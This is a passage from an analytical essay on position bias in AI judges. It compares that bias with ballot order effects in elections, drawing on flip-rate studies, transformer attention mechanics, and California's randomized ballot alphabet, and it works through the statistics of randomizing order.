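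Other judges favor the answer shown first. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four models make 8,000 comparisons of dictionary definitions, and the models chose the first definition 65.7% of the time. If each definition came first equally often and the prompt ruled out ties, the net order effect is 31 points. The models also strongly preferred their own definitions, so if those came first more often than second, some of the apparent primacy would be self-preference.

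Order still changes many verdicts from more recent models. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. The judges compared two versions of the same chatbot answer, with the same advertisement in different places, such as before the answer and near its end. They answered six questions about each pair, including which version read more smoothly and which was better overall, and could declare a tie.

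The most consistent of the eight judges changed 24.4% of its verdicts when the order of the two versions was swapped, and the average across all eight was 31.4%. These figures include changes to or from a tie, so the rate at which judges switched from one version to the other may be considerably lower. The figures also don't show whether the judges favored the version shown first or second. The pairs were unusually close because the two versions were almost identical apart from where the advertisement appeared.

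### The quality gap between the answers

Judges change their verdicts most often when the two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap from the results of the comparisons. For each model, they counted a consistent win as 1, a consistent loss as 0, and a tie or a changed verdict as one half. The gap is the distance between the model's average and one half. Every judge was more consistent when the gap was larger.

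Part of this relationship follows from how the measure is defined. Each verdict that changes counts as one half, so if a share f of verdicts change, the model's average must lie between f/2 and 1 − f/2, and the gap cannot exceed (1 − f)/2. For example, a gap of 0.4 is possible only if at most 20% of verdicts change, whatever the real difference in quality.

Small gaps went with many changed verdicts, which is more informative because it did not have to happen. A judge could consistently prefer one model on half of the questions and the other model on the rest, which would produce no gap and no changed verdicts. Wang and colleagues had already found a similar pattern when they measured the difference between the two answers' scores instead.

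The quality gap predicts a judge's consistency much better than it predicts which slot the judge favors. Shi and colleagues used regressions to predict both from the judge, the task, the competing model, the quality gap and the length of the texts. On MTBench, leaving out the quality gap increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%, about as much as leaving out the judge's identity. Leaving out the gap increased the unexplained variation in which slot was favored by only 1.5%, while leaving out the judge's identity increased it by 46%. Length made very little difference to either outcome.

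The *BayesJudge* results illustrate how differences in quality can make a judge's position bias look smaller. Ignoring ties, the model implies that D, the first-slot preference between two equally good answers, is tanh(β), where β is the judge's position term. This gives −0.98 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, −0.52 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The net order effects in the actual pairs were smaller, at −79, −25 and −3 points, at least partly because some summaries were good enough to win from either slot.

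Zarei and colleagues deliberately used closely matched pairs. Four open-weight models each summarized the 200 articles, all from the *Guardian*'s science section. When the first drafts were compared, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, so the researchers set a target of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and sent it back for revision until it was within 10% of the target, telling the model only how many words to add or remove. After these revisions, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

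When the two texts in a pair were nearly equal in length and the judges had to choose a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they have to choose but detect little difference in quality. That might make flips more common on the most similar pairs, but pairs with flips were only slightly more similar in meaning than the others, averaging 0.876 versus 0.868 on a standard measure that gives identical texts a score of 1.

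That result neither confirms nor refutes the explanation. The two summaries in almost every pair were very similar, so similarity varied little across pairs. Similarity is also a poor measure of equal quality, because two summaries can share most of their content while only one contains a serious error.

Flips also make it harder to rank summaries from a judge's verdicts. To rank three summaries, the judge has to name a consistent winner in all three pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1, with the article placed first, did this for 117 of 800 sets of three, and the steadiest judge did it for 365. When a judge did decide all three pairs, it almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

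### The layout of the prompt

Zarei and colleagues ran every comparison in two layouts, one with the article before the two summaries and one with it after them. The next table converts their forced-choice results.

| Judge | Article first, flip rate | Article first, net order effect | Summaries first, flip rate | Summaries first, net order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 51 points | 33% | −18 points |
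| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 13 points | 24% | −1 point |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 4 points | 49% | −32 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | −7 points | 46% | −26 points |

Moving the article to the end shifted all four judges toward the second slot, by 14 to 70 points, and turned primacy into recency for three of them. Zarei and colleagues describe the pattern as a preference for the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when the article comes last. This description fits seven of the eight cases, though one of them by only a single point. The exception is GPT-4o-mini, which leaned toward the second slot in both layouts.

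The layout comparison also helps to separate the effect of position from the effect of labels. The first summary in these prompts is always called "Summary A", so a preference for the letter A would look like primacy. The sample reply in the instructions, in which A wins, could have the same effect. But the labels and the sample reply stayed the same when the article moved, so they cannot explain why the judges' preferences shifted.

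Judges do not prefer the adjacent summary under every prompt, however. *BayesJudge* also placed the article first, yet all three of its judges leaned toward the second slot. GPT-4o-mini, the only judge used in both studies, behaved consistently across them. The two prompts also differ in other ways, including the tie option and the form of the reply, and the summaries came from different systems. A researcher who changes a prompt's layout therefore has to measure the order effect again, because its size and direction can't be assumed.

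No single layout was best for all four judges. Placing the article first nearly halved the flip rate for GPT-5-mini but raised it from 33% to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Ties and separate criteria

Adding an "Equal" option to the ordinary prompt usually did not make judges more consistent across the two orders, although it should help if they fall back on position when two answers are close. The option reduced the flip rate in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, but total disagreement between the two orders rose in six. The judges often chose a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other.

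The "Equal" option also changed verdicts when the judge did not choose it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on one of 1,200 pairs, but its share of first-slot choices rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, which increased its net order effect from 51 to 69 points. Across the judges and layouts, the new wording reversed between 10% and 24% of the verdicts that named a winner under both prompts. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, much of that was ordinary variation between runs. The other two judges varied little when the prompt stayed the same, so most of their reversals came from the wording.

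Zarei and colleagues then combined the tie option with two further changes. The judge compared the summaries on four criteria instead of making one overall choice: factual consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Before the comparison, in a step the researchers call reflection, it wrote a short analysis of each summary separately, without naming a winner. The judge saw the same two analyses in both orders, so any change in its verdict came from the comparison and not from a new reading of the summaries.

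To separate the effects, they tested the comparison by criterion with neither the tie option nor reflection, with each alone, and with both. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, the two orders disagreed on 82.2% of comparisons with neither, 61.1% with the tie option alone, 63.2% with reflection alone, and 36.4% with both. Using both gave the lowest disagreement for every judge and layout, reducing it by 44% to 65%.

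The baseline for those percentages is high because forcing a choice on each criterion had increased disagreement in seven of the eight cases. The table includes the ordinary prompt for comparison. Its last column gives the share of comparisons in which the same summary won in both orders under the combined method.

| Judge and layout | Disagreement, one overall forced choice | Disagreement, forced choice by criterion | Disagreement, by criterion with ties and reflection | Same winner in both orders |
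|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
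| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The combined method reduced disagreement by 21% to 66% relative to the ordinary forced-choice prompt in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 28% to 36%. The improvement will therefore probably be less dependable than the published range of 44% to 65% suggests for anyone already using a single overall question.

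However, the combined method leaves far fewer pairs with a consistent winner. The judges answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%, compared with 47% to 76% under the ordinary forced-choice prompt. The loss varied by criterion. Under the combined method, the share with a consistent winner ranged from 12% to 69% on informativeness but never exceeded 11% on fluency.

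Even when a judge abstains on close pairs, its remaining verdicts can still be unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner both before and after the summaries swapped places, it picked the same slot twice in 42% of comparisons with the article first in the prompt and 51% with the summaries first. Random choices would do so 50% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b, the share was between 7% and 21%, so their remaining verdicts depended much more on the summaries themselves.

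Disagreement was greatest on informativeness, with a median of 42.7% across judges and layouts, compared with 4.0% for fluency. Two summaries of equal length can include different facts, and the judge has to decide which facts matter more. Most modern summaries are fluent, and most judges called that criterion a tie. This pattern fits the idea of position as a fallback somewhat better than the similarity scores do, because most judges flipped where the summaries differed in ways that were hard to weigh.

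No human rated these summaries, so greater consistency does not show that the judges became more accurate. Some evidence suggests that they used ties sensibly. Under the ordinary prompt, pairs that a judge called equal in both orders were more similar on average (0.893) than pairs on which it named a winner both times (0.865).

But how often a judge declares a tie also depends on its settings. On the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 2.3% at its highest. Each figure comes from a single run.

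### Scale, language and reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and GPT-5.2. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions or found an answer in one of 20 documents, and every question had a known correct answer. The study did not test pairwise judging. Li and colleagues moved the correct option or document to different positions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

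This gap can be small even when a model strongly prefers one slot. Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of the questions and picks the first option on the rest. It scores 100% when the correct answer comes first and 90% when it comes anywhere else, a gap of 10 points. Yet it chose entirely by position on the questions it could not answer. Close pairwise judgments are much more like those questions than the ones it could answer, which may be why Li and colleagues found smaller effects than the studies of judges did.

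The next table gives the gap for six of the models on the multiple-choice questions. The middle column shows the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The last column gives the largest gap among Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, again with that phrase added.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Largest gap in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points | 20.1 points (Spanish) |
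| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points | 29.5 points (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points | 7.0 points (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 12.4 points (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points | 3.4 points (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points | 20.8 points (Chinese) |

Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but the trend is uneven. When answering directly in English, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than its smaller predecessor. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and helped most where the gap had been large.

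Examples in the prompt could make position bias much worse. When Li and colleagues added five questions with answers but no reasoning, the gap rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The examples may suggest that some positions are more likely to be correct. Adding reasoning to the examples reduced the gaps to 5.5 and 1.0 points.

Results in English did not carry over reliably to other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and between 4.1 and 6.0 in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, but 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had almost no gap in four of the five languages but a very large one in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 was the only model with a gap below four points in all five.

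The gaps were mostly smaller in the document test, where each model's average gap across four languages was between 2.2 and 8.0 points. Most models did best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the 20 and worst when it was in the middle. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Each position had only 500 questions per language, and the gap between the best and worst of five positions will be above zero even for a model with no position bias.

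Based on evidence from two DeepSeek models, Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias. With its thinking mode on, DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost equally accurate wherever the correct option or document appeared. On the multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied little with the position of the correct option even without thinking mode, so there was little bias for that mode to reduce.

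Pairwise judges that reason also change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o1-mini changed 24% of its verdicts on MTBench and 16% on DevBench, compared with 18% and 17% for GPT-4. GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, had the lowest flip rates of the four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested, but it still flipped on about a quarter of pairs when it had to pick a winner. Noise may account for many of those flips, though.

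Larger judges tend to be less affected by order, but not always. On DevBench, Llama 3.1 8B changed 53% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 405B changed 21%. But Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer and much smaller than the 405B model, changed only 11%. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-OSS-120b, yet it changed its verdicts about twice as often when the article came first.

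## Whether findings about voters carry over to AI judges

The case for applying ballot remedies to AI judges has three premises:

1. Voters lean on position when they know little about the candidates.
2. AI judges lean on position when two answers are hard to tell apart.
3. Remedies that show every option equally often in every slot work whatever the reason position matters.

If all three premises hold, the remedies should transfer. This conclusion depends mostly on the premise about remedies, because if that premise is true, balancing the order helps with AI judges even if they have nothing in common with voters. The similarity between voters and judges matters instead for whether findings about the size, direction and causes of order effects also transfer.

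### Weak information and close answers

Election research supports the claim about voters well. Firoozi and Carney, for example, estimate that the gain from first place falls to about zero for the offices people search for most. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) also supports it, with two laboratory experiments on 464 people in which a load on working memory strengthened primacy and people with more working memory showed less bias. But lack of knowledge can't be the whole cause, because incumbents in California gain more from first place than challengers do.

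The evidence about judges is more mixed. Shi and colleagues found that every judge was more consistent when the quality gap was larger. Models are also more consistent on questions that have a right answer. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), four models had an average consistency of 0.485 on objective questions and 0.328 on subjective ones when the order of the options changed. Paraphrasing the question had far less effect, with consistency at 0.913. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models resisted position bias better on factual questions than on questions of human preference.

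Other results fit the premise poorly. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs with flips were barely more similar than the rest. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked nine models each survey question 50 times and used the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. People are less affected by changes to a question when they are confident of their opinion. In seven of the nine models, however, uncertainty had no relation to how far the answers shifted, and in the other two the relation was weak. Those models are old, and option order was only one of five changes tested. The premise still seems to hold as a tendency, but it is not a reliable way to identify the verdicts that position decided.

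Voters and AI judges also differ in what they know about their options. A voter in an obscure race may know nothing about two candidates who differ greatly. A judge has both answers in full, so if it has difficulty choosing, the answers may be equally good or it may be unable to recognize the difference. Choosing by position does little harm to accuracy when the answers are equally good, but the harm may be serious when one contains an error that the judge missed. In both cases the verdict changes when the answers are swapped, so the change alone doesn't show which case it is.

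### Language models as voters and survey respondents

Several experiments have put language models in the place of voters or survey respondents. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) builds on an online experiment in which 180 students voted on how Zurich should spend 60,000 Swiss francs, choosing among 24 city projects. The researchers gave the same list to 180 simulated voters run on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 run on LLaMA-2, then repeated the vote with the list reversed, and again with only the project numbers reversed.

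Both changes altered the collective rankings. Reversing the list reshuffled LLaMA-2's ranking almost completely. The rank correlation with its original ranking was −0.2, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing the numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. However, neither model showed primacy, since a project's rank had no significant correlation with its place on the list. The students all saw the same order, so the experiment can't show whether people's rankings would have changed less.

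In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compare how list position affects language models and people. They adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people sampled songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands. For each of 13 models, 1,440 simulated listeners each saw 48 new song titles in a fresh random order and chose four whose lyrics they would read. Most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favored early titles, and people in Music Lab favored early songs much more strongly.

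The comparison is loose, because the people heard music and chose how many songs to sample. Like election returns, it also measures only the net lean. Still, GPT-4o mini leaned toward early titles here and toward the second slot when it judged summaries, so even one model's behavior on a long list is a poor guide to its behavior as a judge.

In other experiments, models responded to order and people apparently did not. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a human experiment that varied which of two people the text presented first. After excluding variation explained by other factors, order explained 11.6% of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and 26.9% in GPT-4o's. It explained 0.2% in people's answers, which could be chance. These percentages may exaggerate the contrast. One model's repeated answers probably vary less than those of hundreds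 of people, so a shift of the same size would explain more of the variation in the model's answers.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) changed the order of questions, not options, in a survey experiment about affordable housing. The main estimate shifted by 0.10 to 0.37 in the four models and by 0.04 in people. The human figure is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so people may have been as sensitive to order as two of the models.

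Answer order also affects models and people differently in surveys. Tjuatja and colleagues cite evidence that people answering written surveys prefer options at the top of the list. *QSTN* (2025) describes its team's earlier work, in which all nine models tested favored an answer more when it came last. Order effects in human surveys are generally modest, but in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

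In *FlockVote*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated voters in the 2024 US presidential election, the kind of race in which ballot order has almost no effect on real voters. Each simulated voter had a demographic profile and reported a probability of voting for each candidate. The researchers swapped Trump's and Harris's names in the reply template. One simulated voter, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania, gave 0.3 to whichever candidate was listed first and 0.5 to the other. Zhou and colleagues present her as typical of their "swing agents" but don't report how common such voters were.

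### Causes in voters and in transformers

Researchers usually explain ballot order effects by satisficing or limited attention, both of which allow a voter to choose a name without reading the rest of the list. Hashemi and colleagues similarly suggest that people prefer songs near the top of a list because few will study 48 titles. A language model processes its entire prompt before it starts to respond, so a preference for the first answer can't come from failing to reach the second.

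Most current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted mix of tokens. A rule called the causal mask limits that mix to the token itself and the tokens before it.

The mask favors early tokens, and their advantage grows with each layer. If each of three tokens draws equally on everything the mask allows, the third token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. After two layers, the first token supplies 61% of the mix, the second 28% and the third 11%, because the second token now carries part of the first. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share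 approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of what the text means.

Positional encoding, which gives the model information about word order, can pull the other way by weakening attention to distant tokens. For one simple form of it, Wu and colleagues show that after t + 1 layers, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

Here m is the strength of the decay. The first factor is the number of routes by which information can travel x places through the layers, and the second is the penalty for distance. Influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) places back, so stronger decay moves the peak toward recent tokens and more layers move it toward the beginning.

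Training data also affects position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the right item among eight. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favored early positions more. When it was always first or last, networks with positional encoding did best at both ends and worst in the middle. This U-shaped pattern, known as "lost in the middle", did not appear when all positions were equally likely.

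Later work disagrees about how much of the pattern comes from the design of the network. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shape that exists before any training. The mask produces the advantage at the start, and residual connections, which carry each token's own information past the attention step, produce the advantage at the end. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also includes residual connections and closely matches the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. But *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) cautions that no one has proved that the mask and residual connections produce the U-shape in every case. By contrast, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that in small models such as GPT-2, the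 advantage at the end grew from layer to layer and the advantage at the start stayed weak.

Models can develop a primacy effect without learning it from people. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) found one in networks that differ in design from transformers and were trained on an artificial memory task with no human text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found the effect in a network that processes a list in sequence, but not in T5, whose encoder can use tokens in both directions. A voter and a model may therefore both favor the first option for unrelated reasons.

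None of these theories predicts which answer a judge will prefer. Judges of the same basic design favor opposite positions. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models chose early options from long lists even though their patterns of attention differed widely. Labels don't explain the preference either. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), after arbitrary codes had replaced the letters A to D, a Qwen model choosing among images picked the first one 51.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected by chance.

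Decay with distance might explain why the judges tested by Zarei and colleagues usually favored the summary next to the article. If the article comes first, the nearer summary's tokens can draw on it more strongly. If the article comes last, its tokens draw more on the nearer summary. This is a conjecture, because the researchers tested only the judges' answers, not what happened inside the models.

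### Whether balancing depends on the cause

Averaging over both orders cancels position bias between two equally good answers. If the first-slot preference is D, an answer wins (1 + D)/2 of the time when listed first and (1 − D)/2 when listed second. The average is one half, whether D comes from attention, training data or a voter's impatience. In this sense, the premise about remedies is true regardless of why order matters.

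But balancing the order of answers doesn't make a judge accurate. If a judge always picks the first answer, balancing gives every answer a 50% win rate, regardless of quality. Balancing also corrects only biases that depend on position, so a judge that prefers long answers will still prefer them in either position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a judge's taste in presentation. Separating them requires an assumption, some trusted labels, or control over how the answers appear. Position bias is unusually easy to correct because the developer can put the same answer in both positions.

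Position bias is harder to correct when an AI judge compares more answers. *Bias by Necessity* argues that removing the effect of order exactly from a model with a causal mask takes a number of computations that grows as fast as the number of possible orders. Two answers have two possible orders, four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

### Differences that affect correction

An AI judge can compare the same pair in both orders, starting fresh each time, so a developer can find the individual verdicts that depend on position. Rotating the names on ballots can make the total fair to the candidates, but it doesn't show which votes would have changed under a different name order.

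Voters also have different habits, some of which cancel out across an electorate. A single judge can repeat the same habit in comparison after comparison, as Claude-Haiku-4.5 did in *BayesJudge* by favoring the second slot. If a judge has a D of 0.2 and a developer always lists the new model's answers first, the new model will win about 60% of comparisons against an equally good rival, and collecting more comparisons will not reduce this bias.

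If a judge's position bias is stable, repeated runs can measure it in advance. In the repeated runs by Zarei and colleagues, each judge's flip rate varied by less than six points. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed 27 runs of models choosing between texts and found less stability. One GPT-3.5 judge picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. Across all the runs, that rate ranged from 11% to 92%. In the runs where it could be checked, position decided about as many choices when a model judged its own text (42%) as when it judged another model's (41%).

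The form of the question, like the layout of the prompt, can reverse a judge's bias. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned 15.8 points toward the first-listed option when it restated its answer freely, but 23.3 points toward the last-listed one when it had to answer yes or no. But *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 consistently favored the first option, though the effect was about five times as strong under some prompts as under others. On printed ballots, the net effect usually favors the first name, so officials have a reasonable idea of whom a fixed order will help, while developers who reword a prompt have no similar basis for predicting which option will benefit. Balancing the order still works after the prompt changes, but a correction estimated under the old prompt may make the result worse.

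The last difference is the purpose of the choice. An election counts what voters choose, so a vote for the top name is valid, and no outside standard can show that it was wrong. An AI judge's verdict is supposed to reflect the quality of the answers, and it can sometimes be checked against expert judgments or known correct answers. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders can still be wrong. Zarei and colleagues pooled both orders into one verdict per pair and compared their four judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges ranked the four summarizing models similarly overall, but kappa on individual pairs was only 0.29 to 0.52.

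## What randomizing the order does and does not correct

Randomizing the order can mean one draw for a whole election, a separate draw in each county or district, or a fresh draw for each voter or comparison. All three stop officials and developers from choosing who goes first. But a single draw still gives the whole advantage of going first to one candidate, while many draws spread it among the candidates and leave less of the order effect in the result.

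### California's random alphabet

Before 1975, Santa Monica's ballot listed incumbents first and then everyone else, with each group in alphabetical order. Renee Gould and Richard Palmer, who were running against incumbents for the city council in 1973, sued. After a four-day trial, the court found that in a race for four seats, the top four places on the ballot brought candidates extra votes. None of the experts on the challengers' side had studied past elections in Santa Monica. The city had never rotated its ballots, so its returns could not be used to separate the effect of a candidate's popularity from the effect of the candidate's place on the list.

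In *Gould v. Grubb*, a unanimous California Supreme Court held that listing incumbents first violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Tobriner, 1975). The court reasoned that reserving the best places for one class of candidates dilutes the votes of everyone who supports the others, so the city needed a compelling reason to do it. The city argued that listing incumbents first helped voters find them more quickly, but the court replied that the ballot could label them instead. It also struck down alphabetical order, which always favors the same surnames.

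Tobriner called rotation "the most equitable system" but left the choice of method to legislators. He accepted a lottery too, because it gives every candidate an equal chance at the best place and does not keep disadvantaging the same class of candidates. He also warned that a candidate with fewer "conscious" supporters could win a close race because of a high place on the ballot. A lottery does not prevent this, because it equalizes only the candidates' chances before the draw.

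The legislature responded with a random alphabet. According to the California Secretary of State, officials draw the 26 letters in random order on the 82nd day before an election and sort candidates' names by that order instead of the ordinary alphabet. The order applies to every letter of a name, so Campbell comes before Carlson if M was drawn before R.

In statewide races, the names start in the drawn order and rotate through the 80 Assembly districts. Names in state legislative races do not rotate, but if a district crosses a county line, each county holds its own draw. Sacramento County (2026) held one on March 12 for the June primary, and Z was drawn first. Local races held on the same date usually share one statewide alphabet, so the same initials have the advantage in all of them.

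Sacramento County's *Candidate Rotation Information* says the statewide draw is meant to give candidates an equal opportunity to be listed first. Drawing letters does this only if the candidates' surnames start with different letters. Suppose Adams, Allen and Brown are running. B is as likely to be drawn before A as after it, so Brown has a one-in-two chance of being listed first, while Adams and Allen each have a one-in-four chance. Drawing the candidates' names instead would give each of them a one-in-three chance.

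### What the draws showed about voters

Ho and Imai used the lottery to measure order effects in 80 statewide races from 1978 to 2002, with 473 candidates. They also tested 23 of the alphabets and found no sign that officials had drawn them improperly.

In a race with five candidates, the draw determines each candidate's place in District 1, and rotation determines it everywhere else. A candidate who starts third moves up to second in District 2 and first in District 3, and is first again in Districts 8, 13 and so on. Before the draw, every district had a one-in-five chance of listing that candidate first. The candidate's average vote share in the 16 districts where they were first, minus their average in the other 64, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gain from being listed first, meaning that it would be right on average over all possible draws.

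A single draw can still be badly misleading. There are only five possible starting places, and the same groups of 16 districts stay together whichever one is drawn. If one group happens to lean Republican, a Republican listed first there will appear to gain from the position, as George W. Bush did in 2000. Separate draws in each district would make such a coincidence unlikely. One draw followed by rotation provides much less independent evidence than 80 separate draws would, so Ho and Imai averaged their estimates over many races. The table shows the results.

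| Candidates | Gain from first place, general elections | Gain from first place, primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 points | 1.9 points |
| Republicans | −0.06 points | 2.2 points |
| Minor parties | 0.2 to 0.6 points | 0.4 to 6.6 points |
| Candidates for nonpartisan office | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |

The major-party estimates for general elections have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so they rule out large average effects but not small ones. Minor parties' gains in general elections were small in points but large relative to their support. John Hagelin received about 0.1% of California's presidential vote in 2000 and gained an estimated 0.06 points from being listed first. In primaries, major-party candidates gained too. In 7 of 59 primary races, the runner-up's gain from being listed first was statistically significant and may have exceeded the winner's margin.

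### Fair chances and correct outcomes

Suppose that X would beat Y by 51% to 49% if half the voters saw each name first, and that the net order effect is 6 points. X gets 54% of the vote if every ballot lists X first and 48% if every ballot lists X second. A single random draw that sets the order for the whole election treats both candidates equally, but it gives Y the same 50% chance of winning as X, even though X is more popular.

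Ballot order can affect what a local government does after the election. Firoozi and Carney estimate that when an incumbent is listed first, the local government puts about 0.05 fewer tax and bond measures to the voters over the next four years, though the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate.

Randomizing the order separately for each voter nearly eliminates this problem. With 100,000 voters, the share who see X first will typically be within 0.16 percentage points of one half. Multiplying that imbalance by the 6-point order effect gives an error of about 0.01 points in X's vote share, which is far too small to make X lose the election.

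Separate draws by county fall in between. If E is the net order effect and w is each county's share of the voters, the typical error (one standard deviation) is

½ × E × √(sum of w²)

In this example, the error is 3 points with a single draw, 1.5 points if each of four equal counties draws separately, and 0.3 points with 100 equal counties. The error falls less when counties differ in size. If one county has half the voters and 50 others have 1% each, the error is still about 1.5 points, so 51 draws do no better than four draws in equal counties.

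The same formula works for an AI judge if each comparison has its own draw. With n comparisons, the error is E/(2√n). Suppose the net order effect, E, is 20 points and a developer makes 100 comparisons between two models. Each model's answer comes first about 50 times, give or take 5. That imbalance of 5 percentage points, multiplied by 0.20, adds an error of about 1 point to the win rate. With 10,000 comparisons, the error is about 0.1 points.

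Errors from chance imbalance in the order are small compared with ordinary sampling error. If a model wins 60% of the time, its win rate over 100 randomly ordered comparisons has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and chance imbalance in the order accounts for about 4% of the variance. Perfectly balancing the order would therefore make the overall win rate only slightly more precise.

However, the developer has to randomize the order separately for each comparison. A single coin toss for all of them would leave the full error of 10 points. Li and Ding (2026) make the same point about longer lists in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. If an evaluation reuses one random order every time, the averages settle on values that depend on that order.

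Drawing a new random order for each pair corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. If the imaginary Judge 1, which flips on 40 of 100 pairs, sees each pair only once, the winner in those 40 depends on the order drawn, and the developer cannot tell which pairs they are.

### Unequal gains

Candidates may not benefit equally from order effects even if each has the same chance of being listed first. In a two-candidate race, the net order effect must be the same for both, because every vote one candidate gains is a vote the other loses. With more candidates, the effect can differ between them. If Firoozi and Carney's estimates of 2.9 points for incumbents and 0.9 for others held in a five-candidate race, an incumbent would gain an average of 0.58 points from a one-in-five chance of being first, and a challenger would gain 0.18.

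More draws would not close this gap. If the order were drawn again for every voter, the incumbent would reliably gain 0.58 points instead of having a one-in-five chance of gaining 2.9. Randomization also leaves a gap between groups of candidates if some groups gain more than others, as Freeder and colleagues found for non-white candidates. An AI judge that compares answers in pairs avoids the problem within each pair, but one that picks the best of several answers might not.

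### Patterns on ranked ballots

Some elections ask voters to rank the candidates on a grid, with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) studied voters who mark a geometric pattern on the grid regardless of who the candidates are. The simplest pattern is a diagonal, often called a donkey vote, which ranks the candidates in the order printed. Other voters may zigzag down the grid.

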